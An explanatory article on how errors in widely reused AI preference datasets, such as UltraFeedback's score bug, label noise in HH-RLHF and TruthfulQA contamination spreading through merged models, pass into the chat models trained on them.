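# How errors in widely reused preference datasets spread to the models trained on them

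## Preference datasets and how one of them comes to train many models

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between answers to the same prompt, usually written by language models. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". After a chatbot's model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, developers train it on these pairs to push it towards the kind of answer a judge preferred. Good pairs are expensive to collect but nearly free to copy, so many models have been trained on the same few public datasets, including whatever mistakes they contain.

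### One pair

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from the dataset of the same name. A user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements, and four models answered. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the instruction and gave a reason for each rating. Falcon-40B-Instruct wrote two sentences, suggesting the morning or afternoon and advising the user to ask a professional, and got a 3 for lack of detail. GPT-4's own answer, which recommended taking the supplement with a meal containing fat, got a 4. LLaMA2-70B-Chat wrote a long numbered list and UltraLM-13B wrote three paragraphs, and both got a 5.

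Most of this disappears before training. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, the report on a widely copied chat model, give their rule for turning the four rated answers into a pair: the answer with the highest mean rating becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. The mean runs over four aspects, of which instruction-following is only one. But suppose the other three aspects had come out the same way. Two answers would then tie for first place, something arbitrary would have to break the tie, and with probability one in three the rejected answer would be the other one with a 5. (Elsewhere in the same paper the rejected answer is a random *lower-scoring* one, which would rule this out. The two descriptions don't quite match.)

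Only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer remain. The ratings, the reasons for them, the two unused answers and the names of the models that wrote the answers are gone. A pair with nearly equal ratings therefore looks the same as a pair with very different ones. The remaining text also doesn't identify the judge, so a later user has to trust the documentation for that.

### Collecting and binarizing

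Every preference dataset needs prompts, answers and a judge. The judge may be a person who reads two answers and picks one. Some datasets use online votes instead, treating a highly upvoted Reddit comment as better than one with few upvotes. Since 2023 the judge has often been another language model, which costs less than human labeling and isn't affected by fatigue.

UltraFeedback is the standard example of a preference dataset rated by an AI judge. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then read the four answers to each prompt together and rated them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written scale for each aspect. In a separate pass, it read one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Anyone making preference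 pairs from UltraFeedback therefore has to choose which of the two sets of scores to use.

To measure how often GPT-4 agrees with people, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from chatbot tests. GPT-4 matched an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students matched each other (55 to 58%). Guessing among win, tie and loss would give 33%. A label is therefore not an error just because some reader disputes it. It is the verdict of a particular judge under particular instructions, and the useful question is whether the dataset records that verdict correctly.

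Binarization is the step from several ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer. If the judge simply picked between two answers, there is nothing to convert. With ratings, somebody has to choose a rule, and people have chosen differently. Cui and colleagues paired the answers to each prompt with one another and got 340,025 pairs, somewhat fewer than the six per prompt that four answers allow, presumably because ties yield no pair. Tunstall and colleagues took one pair per prompt. They avoided always rejecting the worst answer because they wanted variety and a harder training task. The data company Argilla made three successive versions of its own, which the Hugging Face collection *preference datasets for dpo* describes: one averages the four aspect ratings, the next removes some prompts that overlap with a test, and the third keeps every rejected answer instead of a random one. (Hugging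 Face is the site where most open models and datasets live.)

The measured effects of the choice of rule are modest. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback twice, using different rules to form the pairs. The average score across their tests was 60.3 with pairs based on the overall score and 61.0 with pairs based on the averaged aspect ratings.

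The rule for labelling one response as chosen may also favour helpfulness over safety. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other models. Two general-purpose scorers ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer for safety alone did so in 45.2%, slightly below chance. The paper interprets this to mean that the single label resolves a conflict between helpfulness and safety in favour of helpfulness. That seems plausible but not firmly established. It rests on one safety scorer, and many of the pairs may have had little bearing on safety, since Cui and colleagues did not set out to include safety conversations.

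### Training on the pairs

Developers use the finished pairs in two main ways. The older one begins with a reward model, a language model whose output layer gives a single number, the score r of an answer to a prompt. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

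Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is much stronger. The label affects this calculation only through the order of the two answers, so swapping them pushes the model in the opposite direction. Cui and colleagues recovered a little of the information that binarization discards by adding the gap between the original ratings to the formula, so that a clear win required a wider gap in scores. Many pipelines cannot do this because they no longer have the ratings.

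Developers next use reinforcement learning to train the policy, the language model whose behaviour they want to change. The policy writes answers to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of a human or AI judge. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as keeps it from collapsing into odd text that happens to score well.

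Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it measures how much more or less likely the policy has become to produce the chosen answer, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model, and does the same for the rejected answer. Training then widens the gap between these two changes in favor of the chosen answer. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry model, but replaces r with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the starting model's, multiplied by a constant that limits how far the policy may move. The policy generates no answers during DPO and trains only on answers that other models wrote earlier.

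This means DPO needs little compute, which explains much of the copying. Tunstall and colleagues needed two to four hours on 16 graphics processors for a typical run. Their Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4, against 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times the size and had been trained on a large amount of human feedback. Ivison and colleagues later found that PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points over five datasets, but that the choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

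### The datasets that recur

A handful of collections come up again and again in this literature.

- HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, contains choices by people between two answers from related models, for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It has roughly 160,000 pairs, and Ivison and colleagues trained on 158,530 of them.
- UltraFeedback appeared in 2023 with GPT-4 as judge. It has 63,967 prompts with four answers each, and the usual binarized version has about 61,000 training pairs.
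- Nectar, from researchers at Berkeley, also dates from 2023 and also relies on GPT-4, which ranked seven answers to each prompt. Ivison and colleagues used 180,099 pairs from it.
- HelpSteer is Nvidia's dataset of 2023, in which people rated answers on several aspects. It is small by comparison: Ivison and colleagues got 9,270 pairs out of it. HelpSteer2 followed in 2024.
- The Skywork 80K set has no single judge, because the AI company Skywork assembled it in 2024 by selecting pairs from existing public datasets. Its second version has about 77,000 pairs, going by the copy in the Hugging Face collection for *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026).
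- The Tülu mixtures come from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, list separate ones for models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged most of the pairs, and the mixture for the smallest model has around 270,000.

Two component datasets of Tülu 3 have "ultrafeedback" in their names. This could mean that they reuse UltraFeedback's prompts, its labels or just its way of rating answers. Such ambiguity makes it hard to trace a dataset's lineage, the chain of earlier datasets and models used to make it.

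### One dataset, many models

UltraFeedback is the clearest case of reuse, and it is reused partly because it works well. Ivison and colleagues compared 14 preference datasets by running DPO on the same starting model. UltraFeedback with averaged aspect ratings came first, raising the average score from 56.8 to 61.0. Nectar reached 59.2, and HH-RLHF reached 58.1 despite having more than twice as many pairs as UltraFeedback.

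OpenBMB, the open-source group that hosts UltraFeedback, keeps a list titled *Models Trained on Ultra Series*. Its 22 models include Zephyr, three sizes of the Allen Institute's Tülu 2, Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, Stability AI's StableLM Zephyr and the two Starling models from Berkeley. Models from 2023 were still being downloaded often in March 2026, when the list showed 1.29 million downloads for TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, 56,300 for Zephyr-7B-beta and 21,900 for SOLAR. Hugging Face's counter covers about a month, so these are not lifetime totals.

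A model could appear on OpenBMB's list for using only UltraChat, a set of dialogues in the "Ultra Series" that has no preference labels. A second record shows more directly which models used the preference data. An automatic monitor on Hugging Face posts a notice in *Discussion tracking new models trained on HuggingFaceH4/ultrafeedback_binarized* whenever it finds a model whose page names that dataset, the most popular binarized version of UltraFeedback. The notices include converted copies of TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, so the most downloaded model on OpenBMB's list does seem to descend from the preference data. They also include H2O's Danube chat model, the code assistant StarChat2 and nine SambaLingo chat models, for languages from Arabic to Turkish.

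Neither record gives a reliable total. The monitor inflates the number by counting compressed copies as new models (one notice lists seven versions of a single model, TenyxChat), but it also misses every model whose makers did not declare their data. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of dozens of distinct models and far more copies.

Researchers are still reusing these datasets. In March 2026, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained on both HH-RLHF and binarized UltraFeedback in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. The collection for *The Flip Side of RLHF*, a paper from May, includes two reformatted copies of UltraFeedback. In August, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three models on the binarized version in the main experiments of *PLC-DPO*. Using an old dataset is reasonable in research papers like these, since a new training method is easiest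 to judge on data that everyone else has used. But it also keeps UltraFeedback in use long after better judges than the GPT-4 of 2023 became available.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) write in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that each application would ideally have its own carefully made preference data, but in practice many reward models rely on a few public datasets. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, call open preference datasets essential building blocks for many open models.

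Djuhera and colleagues note that most of the strongest models come without their preference pairs. Lambert and colleagues found that, as of November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had released its post-training data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF is a partial exception, but it dates from 2022. Public evidence about errors in preference data therefore comes almost entirely from open models, most of them small. The leading laboratories can afford more checking, but nobody outside them can tell whether their private datasets have the same faults.

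Three kinds of error matter here. A label can be wrong, meaning that it differs from what the stated judge would have decided under the stated instructions. This happened to some UltraFeedback answers because of a bug in their overall scores. Training prompts can include questions from a test, so that a model later does better on that test than its ability warrants. A record can also give the wrong judge, author, source or version. For example, Afzali and colleagues list training on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels under the heading "Human". Biologists have had a similar problem with cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories grow and share. Many cell lines were mislabeled (often they were really HeLa, a fast-growing cancer line), and researchers went on using them for decades after the error was known.

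## When a preference label is wrong

A preference pair is mislabelled if its recorded label differs from the one the stated judge would give under the stated instructions. The judge for UltraFeedback is GPT-4, so someone could disagree with many of the dataset's labels without showing that any pair is mislabelled. To show that, they would need evidence that GPT-4 would rate the other answer higher under the same instructions.

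### Telling an error from a disagreement

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, put a similar idea into a formula. They treat a label as the product of two stages. First the judge forms a preference, and then something outside the judgment, such as a distraction or a malicious edit, may flip the record. If p is the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B, and ε is the probability of a flip, then

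P(the record has A as chosen) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If a judge prefers answer A 90% of the time and one label in ten is flipped, A appears as the chosen answer in 82% of records. If the judge is equally likely to prefer either answer, A is chosen in 50% of records whatever the flip rate, so flips among near-ties make almost no measurable difference.

The formula also shows why labels alone can't reveal how many of them are wrong. If A is labeled as chosen 70% of the time, the judge may prefer it 70% of the time with no flips, or 75% of the time with a flip rate of 10%. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence, such as the judge's written reasons or a second verdict from the same judge.

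Much of the earlier work used one flip rate for a whole dataset, which amounts to assuming that errors are random. Xu and colleagues think this is unrealistic and let the flip rate, ε, vary from pair to pair, depending on the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model scores them. When flipped labels are concentrated among answers that share a feature, the error is systematic, and a model can learn it as if it were a preference.

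Four cases show what the definition includes.

The first kind of wrong label is an annotator's slip. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF in which a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggests talking with the dog and letting it explain what it needs. The rejected answer suggests a large dog bed, a throw pillow and toys. The pair is almost certainly mislabelled, although nobody can go back and ask the annotator, who may just have found the chosen answer funny.

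A software fault is easier to establish when the judge's original verdict is also recorded somewhere else. If GPT-4 gave an answer 1 out of 10 and the file contains a 10, the label is wrong no matter how good anyone thinks the answer is.

Two annotators with different values can label the same pair in opposite ways without either label being wrong. One may prefer a direct answer, for example, and the other a follow-up question. Whether a label is wrong depends on whose preference it is meant to represent. If the labels are documented as a panel's majority view but the file contains one member's vote, that label can be wrong even though the member voted honestly.

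The last case is an answer that is helpful but unsafe. Safety was not among the four aspects that GPT-4 rated for UltraFeedback, so a clear and accurate answer to a dangerous request can be correctly labelled as chosen. The same label would be a mistake in a dataset whose annotators were told to pick the less harmful answer. Even with that instruction, the correct label may be unclear. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant) argues that what a model should do in safety cases has no clear ground truth, and that annotators' social backgrounds and personal circumstances affect their answers.

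### The UltraFeedback score bug

In November 2023 Argilla was preparing data for Notus, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Its staff loaded UltraFeedback into the company's annotation tool and sorted the chosen answers by score. Some answers with the top score looked bad. When the staff displayed GPT-4's written critique next to each score, they found harsh critiques beside scores of 10.

On 27 November, dvsrepo (2023), a developer on the project, described the fault in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*. Answers that GPT-4 had scored lowest, at 1 or less, had ended up with high scores, usually 10 but apparently sometimes 8.0 or 7.5. The developer had gone through a few hundred answers with a score of 10, and most were useless according to GPT-4's own explanations.

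Those numbers look like the result of multiplying by ten. Code written to convert fractional scores, such as 0.8 for 8 out of 10, would also turn a genuine 1 into a 10. Nobody in the thread confirms this explanation, but it would fit a colleague's observation that answers scored from 8 to just below 10 seemed mostly fine, even when their critiques read as very negative.

To count the bad cases, the colleague ran the critiques of the top-scoring answers through a small sentiment classifier. About 1,800 answers had a score of 10 but a critique that the classifier rated below 0.3 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Argilla's announcement gives a figure of roughly 2,000 problematic examples. The filter was crude, so the true number may well be higher. The classifier rated one critique as 99% positive even though the critique said the model had ignored the instruction and produced no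 output, perhaps because polite advice followed.

Binarization made the bug worse. The two thousand answers with false 10s are less than 1% of the 255,864 that GPT-4 scored, but they affect about 3% of the prompts, because the answer with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one. The error systematically presents the worst answers, including empty and off-task ones, as examples to imitate.

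Zephyr's training data appears to have had this problem. Tunstall and colleagues described averaging the four aspect ratings, but according to Argilla, the pairs used to train Zephyr were based on the overall scores in GPT-4's critiques. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also reports that the binarized dataset used the overall scores, and Afzali and colleagues identify that dataset as the one used for Zephyr. The pairs therefore probably did not come from averaging the aspect ratings.

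Argilla reported the bug to UltraFeedback's makers and to the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr. To fix the scores, dvsrepo proposed finding the affected answers, dividing their scores by ten and publishing a clean version for others to build on. Meanwhile, Argilla avoided the overall scores and made its own preference pairs from the mean of the four aspect ratings.

### Notus against Zephyr

Argilla then trained Notus with Zephyr's recipe, changing only the preference data. The new rule changed the chosen answer in about half the cases, but the two models scored almost the same. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose from 90.60% for Zephyr to 91.42% for Notus. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the difference is about seven wins, well within sampling error. On MT-Bench, the score fell from 7.34 to 7.30.

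Results on standard academic tests were mixed too. The average score rose from 52.15 to 52.89. Scores rose by 2.4 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and fell by 3.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result means little because both models had trained on prompts from that test.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of fixing the bug, because the bug explains perhaps 2,000 of the roughly 30,000 pairs whose chosen answer changed, or about one in fifteen. The rest changed because an average of four ratings and a single overall score often favour different answers, even when both are recorded correctly.

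A clean test would train two otherwise identical models on preferences chosen by overall score, one with the faulty scores left in and one with only those scores repaired. Argilla hadn't run this test, and said it was still an open question whether ratings or repaired critique scores work better.

Cui and colleagues trained two reward models on UltraFeedback mixed with other datasets, one using the averaged aspect ratings and one using the overall scores. On three sets of human judgments, the two models were within a point of each other. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, the model trained on aspect ratings agreed with people 65.2% of the time, and the one trained on overall scores 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the aspect ratings are more precise, or that GPT-4 applied a more consistent standard because it rated all four answers together on each aspect. False 10s may also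 have contributed, if they were in the data at the time.

Notus changed very little when half of its chosen answers changed. The likely reason is that both rules usually picked a decent answer and the tests were too coarse to show the difference. If so, the tests would also be poor at detecting a fault in 3% of the pairs, even a serious one.

### How many labels are wrong

A true count of mislabelled pairs would mean going back to the judges, so researchers estimate the number by comparing labels with something else. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels at odds with what a model predicts from the rest of the data. They got the following shares of suspect items:

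| Dataset | Judge | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People (Reddit votes) | 355,456 | 47.77% |

A flag means that a label is surprising given the text, which doesn't prove that the label is wrong. Flags are probably weakest as evidence of error in HH-RLHF. The dataset has roughly 160,000 pairs but is counted as 321,600 items, which suggests that Pan and colleagues treated every answer as a separate item, good if an annotator had chosen it and bad otherwise. But annotators only said which of two answers was better. Yeh and colleagues quote a pair from HH-RLHF in which a user asks for the smallest breed of dog. The chosen answer says that the assistant doesn't really know, and the rejected one asks whether the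 user has a specific type in mind. Neither is good. A classifier given only the chosen answer will reasonably predict "bad" and flag the label, even if the comparison was fair.

The SHP figure warrants the same caution. Reddit votes depend on timing and on the other comments in the thread, so predicting from a comment alone whether it scored higher than the one it was paired with may be nearly impossible. A flag rate close to one half could mean that half the labels are wrong, but a classifier that had learned almost nothing would also produce it. The three datasets at the top of the table have ratings of individual answers, which Pan and colleagues split at the median into high and low in their main experiments. A high or low rating is much easier to predict from a single answer than the outcome of a comparison.

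Yeh and colleagues compared the human labels in HH-RLHF with the preferences of eight reward models that did well on a standard test. None of the models agreed with the human label in 7.11% of pairs, between one and three agreed in another 18.66%, and all eight agreed in 37.07%. Fewer than four models agreed with the label in 39% of the pairs about harmlessness, compared with 21% of those about helpfulness.

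HH-RLHF has an apparent error rate of 7%, 26% or 39%, depending on the method and the threshold for calling a label wrong. Estimates for UltraFeedback vary similarly. Cleanlab flagged 6.09% of its items, but the two general-purpose scorers in *Helpful or Safe?* disagreed with the labels on about a quarter of its pairs.

Cleanlab uses predictions from a model trained on the same labels it is checking, so it can miss errors that are common enough for the model to learn. Outside reward models avoid this problem but have their own biases. Some models in the committee, for instance, were trained on GPT-4's judgments and may disagree with the 2022 crowdworkers over style alone. The estimates are therefore much more useful for finding pairs to inspect than for measuring error rates.

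### Six sources of unreliable labels

Yeh and colleagues sampled 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, 40 from each of four levels of committee agreement, and had three annotators judge every pair. Unlike the original annotators, these three could rate both answers as good or both as bad, and they had to explain their choice.

The annotators agreed only moderately. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from just over 0.2 to above 0.4 across the groups. That fits with the 55 to 58% agreement among the students who checked GPT-4's judgments for Cui and colleagues. Agreement was higher on harmlessness than on helpfulness, apparently because the annotators found it easy to agree that both answers were bad.

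Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability from the annotators' notes. The table gives each source's share in three kinds of problem pair: those where the whole committee and most of the annotators rejected the original label, those where most annotators called both answers bad, and those from groups where the annotators disagreed a lot.

| Source | Label rejected | Both bad | Annotators split |
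|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling by a person | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only the errors in the first row clearly meet the definition of a mislabelled pair. In one example, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The chosen answer suggests board games again, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

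The next three rows describe honest disagreement. A travel question may get one answer about shopping and another about a zoo, and the better one depends on the traveller. Annotators can also differ over whether a direct answer is better than a clarifying question. Or they may agree that both answers are weak, but one annotator thinks the wording of the first is just good enough.

The form itself causes the errors in the last two rows. If both answers explain how to cheat in an exam and the form has no option to reject both, the annotator has to pick one. The label records a real choice but gives almost no information about harmlessness. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option so that developers can leave such pairs out.

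The 64% in the first row supports a more careful estimate of clear mistakes. The percentages in that column are consistent with 33 pairs, 21 of them mislabelled. If so, about half of the 40 sampled pairs with no committee support were clear mistakes. Such pairs make up 7.11% of HH-RLHF, so these mistakes would be a little under 4% of the dataset. Mislabelled pairs where at least one reward model agreed with the wrong label would add to this. The estimate is rough because the sample is very small, but it is based on people reading the pairs, and it is about a tenth of the Cleanlab estimate.

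Some faults in HH-RLHF wouldn't appear in a count of wrong labels. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a manual and automated audit of the dataset, found conceptualization failures, gaps in coverage, and quality problems. If an annotator faithfully follows a badly conceived notion of harm, the label will be correct under the instructions.

### One verdict for helpfulness and safety

The evidence that UltraFeedback's labels favour helpfulness over safety comes from *Helpful or Safe?*, which re-scored 500 pairs. The three scores for each pair came from only two models. A Skywork reward model, whose training data did not include UltraFeedback, supplied one score. ArmoRM supplied its usual score, which combines ratings on several attributes, and a separate safety score learned from a safety dataset unrelated to UltraFeedback.

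ArmoRM's combined score agreed with 74.6% of UltraFeedback's labels, while its safety score agreed with 45.2%. Both scores come from the same model, so the gap is due to what they measure and not to a difference between models.

The labels agreed with the safety score on 226 of the 500 pairs (45.2%), while coin flips would agree on 250 on average. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The overall shortfall is small, but it could hide a strong preference for the less safe answer in a minority of pairs. Suppose that safety mattered in 100 of the pairs and that the labels agreed with the safety score on half of the other 400. To reach a total of 226, the labels would have to go against the safer answer in 74 of the 100 pairs where safety mattered. Scoring only the pairs where safety is at stake would test this directly.

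GPT-4 was not instructed to rate safety, so none of this makes the labels wrong. The problem arises when a developer trains a model on the assumption that "chosen" means "better in every respect".

### Whether there was a preference to record

The definition of a mislabelled pair assumes that the judge had a preference and that the label recorded it wrongly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no preference. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper starts from a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

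Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why describing the same outcome as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" leads to different choices. Annotators may also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking the same person twice can reveal that they had no preference or made one up on the spot, but not that they consistently interpret the question differently from other annotators.

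Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistency in two datasets with numerical ratings. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, they compared scores that the same person had given to nearly identical exchanges. Of 683 comparisons, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) differed by that much. Fifteen points is only about one standard deviation of the annotators' usual shifts, so ordinary scatter would produce many differences that large.

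One annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" answered by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two requests for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although they differed mainly in wording. Of 44 PRISM cases in which a person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, 25 (57%) were judged to reflect no real preference. Because those cases were selected for being inconsistent, the 57% doesn't estimate how many labels in general record no preference. In PluriHarms, 71% of ratings for equivalent prompts agreed to within 15 points.

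Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in PluriHarms does not average out over many annotators. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The rating scale could explain part of this, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

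The evidence concerns ratings, but most preference datasets record comparisons. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 10 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to an insult. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But comparisons can be unreliable too, since psychologists have long known that people sometimes choose A over B and then rate B higher.

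The definition can cover much of this if what the judge "would decide" is a probability, as in the formula from Xu and colleagues. An annotator who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such preferences can be defensible. The 25% of labels where that annotator picks B are not mistakes. If the annotator has no preference at all, neither label can be wrong, and the pair contains no information about what the annotator values.

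No one knows how many pairs are like that, but they are probably common among questions of value and rare where one answer is empty or off-topic. The score bug mostly affected empty or off-topic answers, and it is an error whether or not GPT-4 has genuine preferences, because in about 2,000 cases the score in the file contradicted GPT-4's own written assessment of the answer.

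## Test questions inside preference data

A preference pair can carry the right label and still cause trouble if its prompt comes from a test. A model that trains on the pair and later takes the test has seen the question before. This is benchmark contamination: the training data contains material from a test that somebody later uses to score the model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute counts both deliberate and accidental cases, and gives web scraping as the most common cause. (People can also plant harmful examples in training data on purpose, but that is a separate security problem.)

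Mislabelling makes a model learn something wrong, while contamination makes its test score unreliable. The model may learn something right from a leaked pair, but an accurate label makes the leak worse because the model then learns the correct answer to a test question. If a model scores 70 on a test that it has partly seen, nobody can fairly compare that score with the 70 of a model that hasn't seen the test, though the first model may still be perfectly good.

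### TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback and Nectar

Cui and colleagues deliberately included all of TruthfulQA's roughly 800 questions in UltraFeedback. They wanted prompts that would draw out both truthful and untruthful answers, and TruthfulQA's reference answers made it easier to judge whether a model's responses were honest. But TruthfulQA has no separate training set, so these were the same questions used to score models.

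The pairs contain answers written by models, not the reference answers, but if the references guided GPT-4's ratings, the labels still bring some information from them into training. Cui and colleagues checked UltraFeedback for runs of 13 words shared with a few other tests, and advised users to clean the data for their own evaluations. Zephyr and Tülu 2 were still trained on the TruthfulQA questions. Nectar also contained TruthfulQA prompts, with TruthfulQA listed as their source in a field of the dataset.

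Lambert, under the username natolambert, gave an early public warning in 2023 in a post titled *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. He posted it on the discussion page of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, which used TruthfulQA as one of its tests. A staff member asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity.

The Tülu 2 team had already used UltraFeedback for DPO when it found the overlap with TruthfulQA. The team's report, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), leaves TruthfulQA out of every comparison that includes a model trained on UltraFeedback and keeps it for comparisons among models that had not used the dataset. This was fair to the other models, but it left the team with one less test and did not change the released models.

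The Allen Institute also published a copy of the binarized dataset without the TruthfulQA prompts, and Argilla did the same for its own version. The old copies stayed online, though, so developers had to know to switch. YodelJudo asked in *TruthfulQA contamination*, on the page of another model trained on the original binarized set, whether that model had the same problem and whether a second version trained on clean data would follow.

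### How much the leak raised scores

In *RLHF progress*, a 2023 post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert noted that Zephyr and Tülu 2 had some of the best TruthfulQA results for models of their kind. Leaked test questions would produce such results, but preference training can also raise TruthfulQA scores without a leak.

The later comparison of 14 datasets by Ivison and colleagues gives some idea of the difficulty. Their starting model scored 56.6 on truthfulness. DPO raised the score to 69.3 with UltraFeedback, 68.2 with Nectar, and 67.4 with 500,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The StackExchange pairs were made from users' votes on posts, with no test questions deliberately added. Training on only 60,908 of them gave a score of 56.2, so the gain depended on having a lot of data. Training on only UltraFeedback's 811 TruthfulQA prompts gave 55.7, slightly below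 the starting model's score.

The result for the 811 prompts is the most direct evidence, and it counts against a large effect. It isn't decisive, because 811 pairs allow only a very short training run, and a model might learn more from the same questions in a longer run with 60,000 other pairs. The 69.3 figure is also inconclusive. The copy of UltraFeedback that Ivison and colleagues used had about 3,000 fewer pairs than the dataset has prompts, so the TruthfulQA prompts may already have been removed. If they had been, the whole gain came from something else. Estimating the effect cleanly would require training two models on the full dataset, one with the leaked questions and one without.

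Lambert also pointed out that GPT-4, UltraFeedback's judge, graded AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, the two tests on which Zephyr and Tülu 2 did best. A model trained to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly may do well on both tests without having seen any of their questions. He called this a form of contamination that is hard to measure, and a search for shared text would not detect it.

### Merges of merges

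The leak spread furthest through merging, in which a developer combines the weights of two or more existing models with the same architecture, for example by averaging them. Merging requires no training or data, and free software had made it possible with a few commands. A merged model can therefore be contaminated even if its developer never used a contaminated dataset.

In late 2023 users traced several such cases on the leaderboard's discussion page, in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. One line of descent went like this:

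1. Nectar contained TruthfulQA prompts.
2. A developer fine-tuned LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO on Nectar.
3. The merged model trinity-v1 included LeoScorpius.
4. Another developer built go-bruins-v2.1.1 on trinity-v1.
5. GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B included go-bruins-v2.1.1.

The problem also spread to models built from the contaminated ones. One participant had just merged go-bruins-v2.1.1 with a model called OpenChat, and asked how to withdraw the merged model from the evaluation queue. Someone else reported a model based on trinity-v1 whose creator hadn't known about the problem.

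A user listed ten suspect models from the leaderboard's top 20, counting only those whose ancestry could be traced. Two of the ten were copies of trinity-v1 under different account names, and for two others the model page was gone and the user relied on memory. Hugging Face staff then tested the models for contamination, found it on at least TruthfulQA, and began to flag the models and hide them by default.

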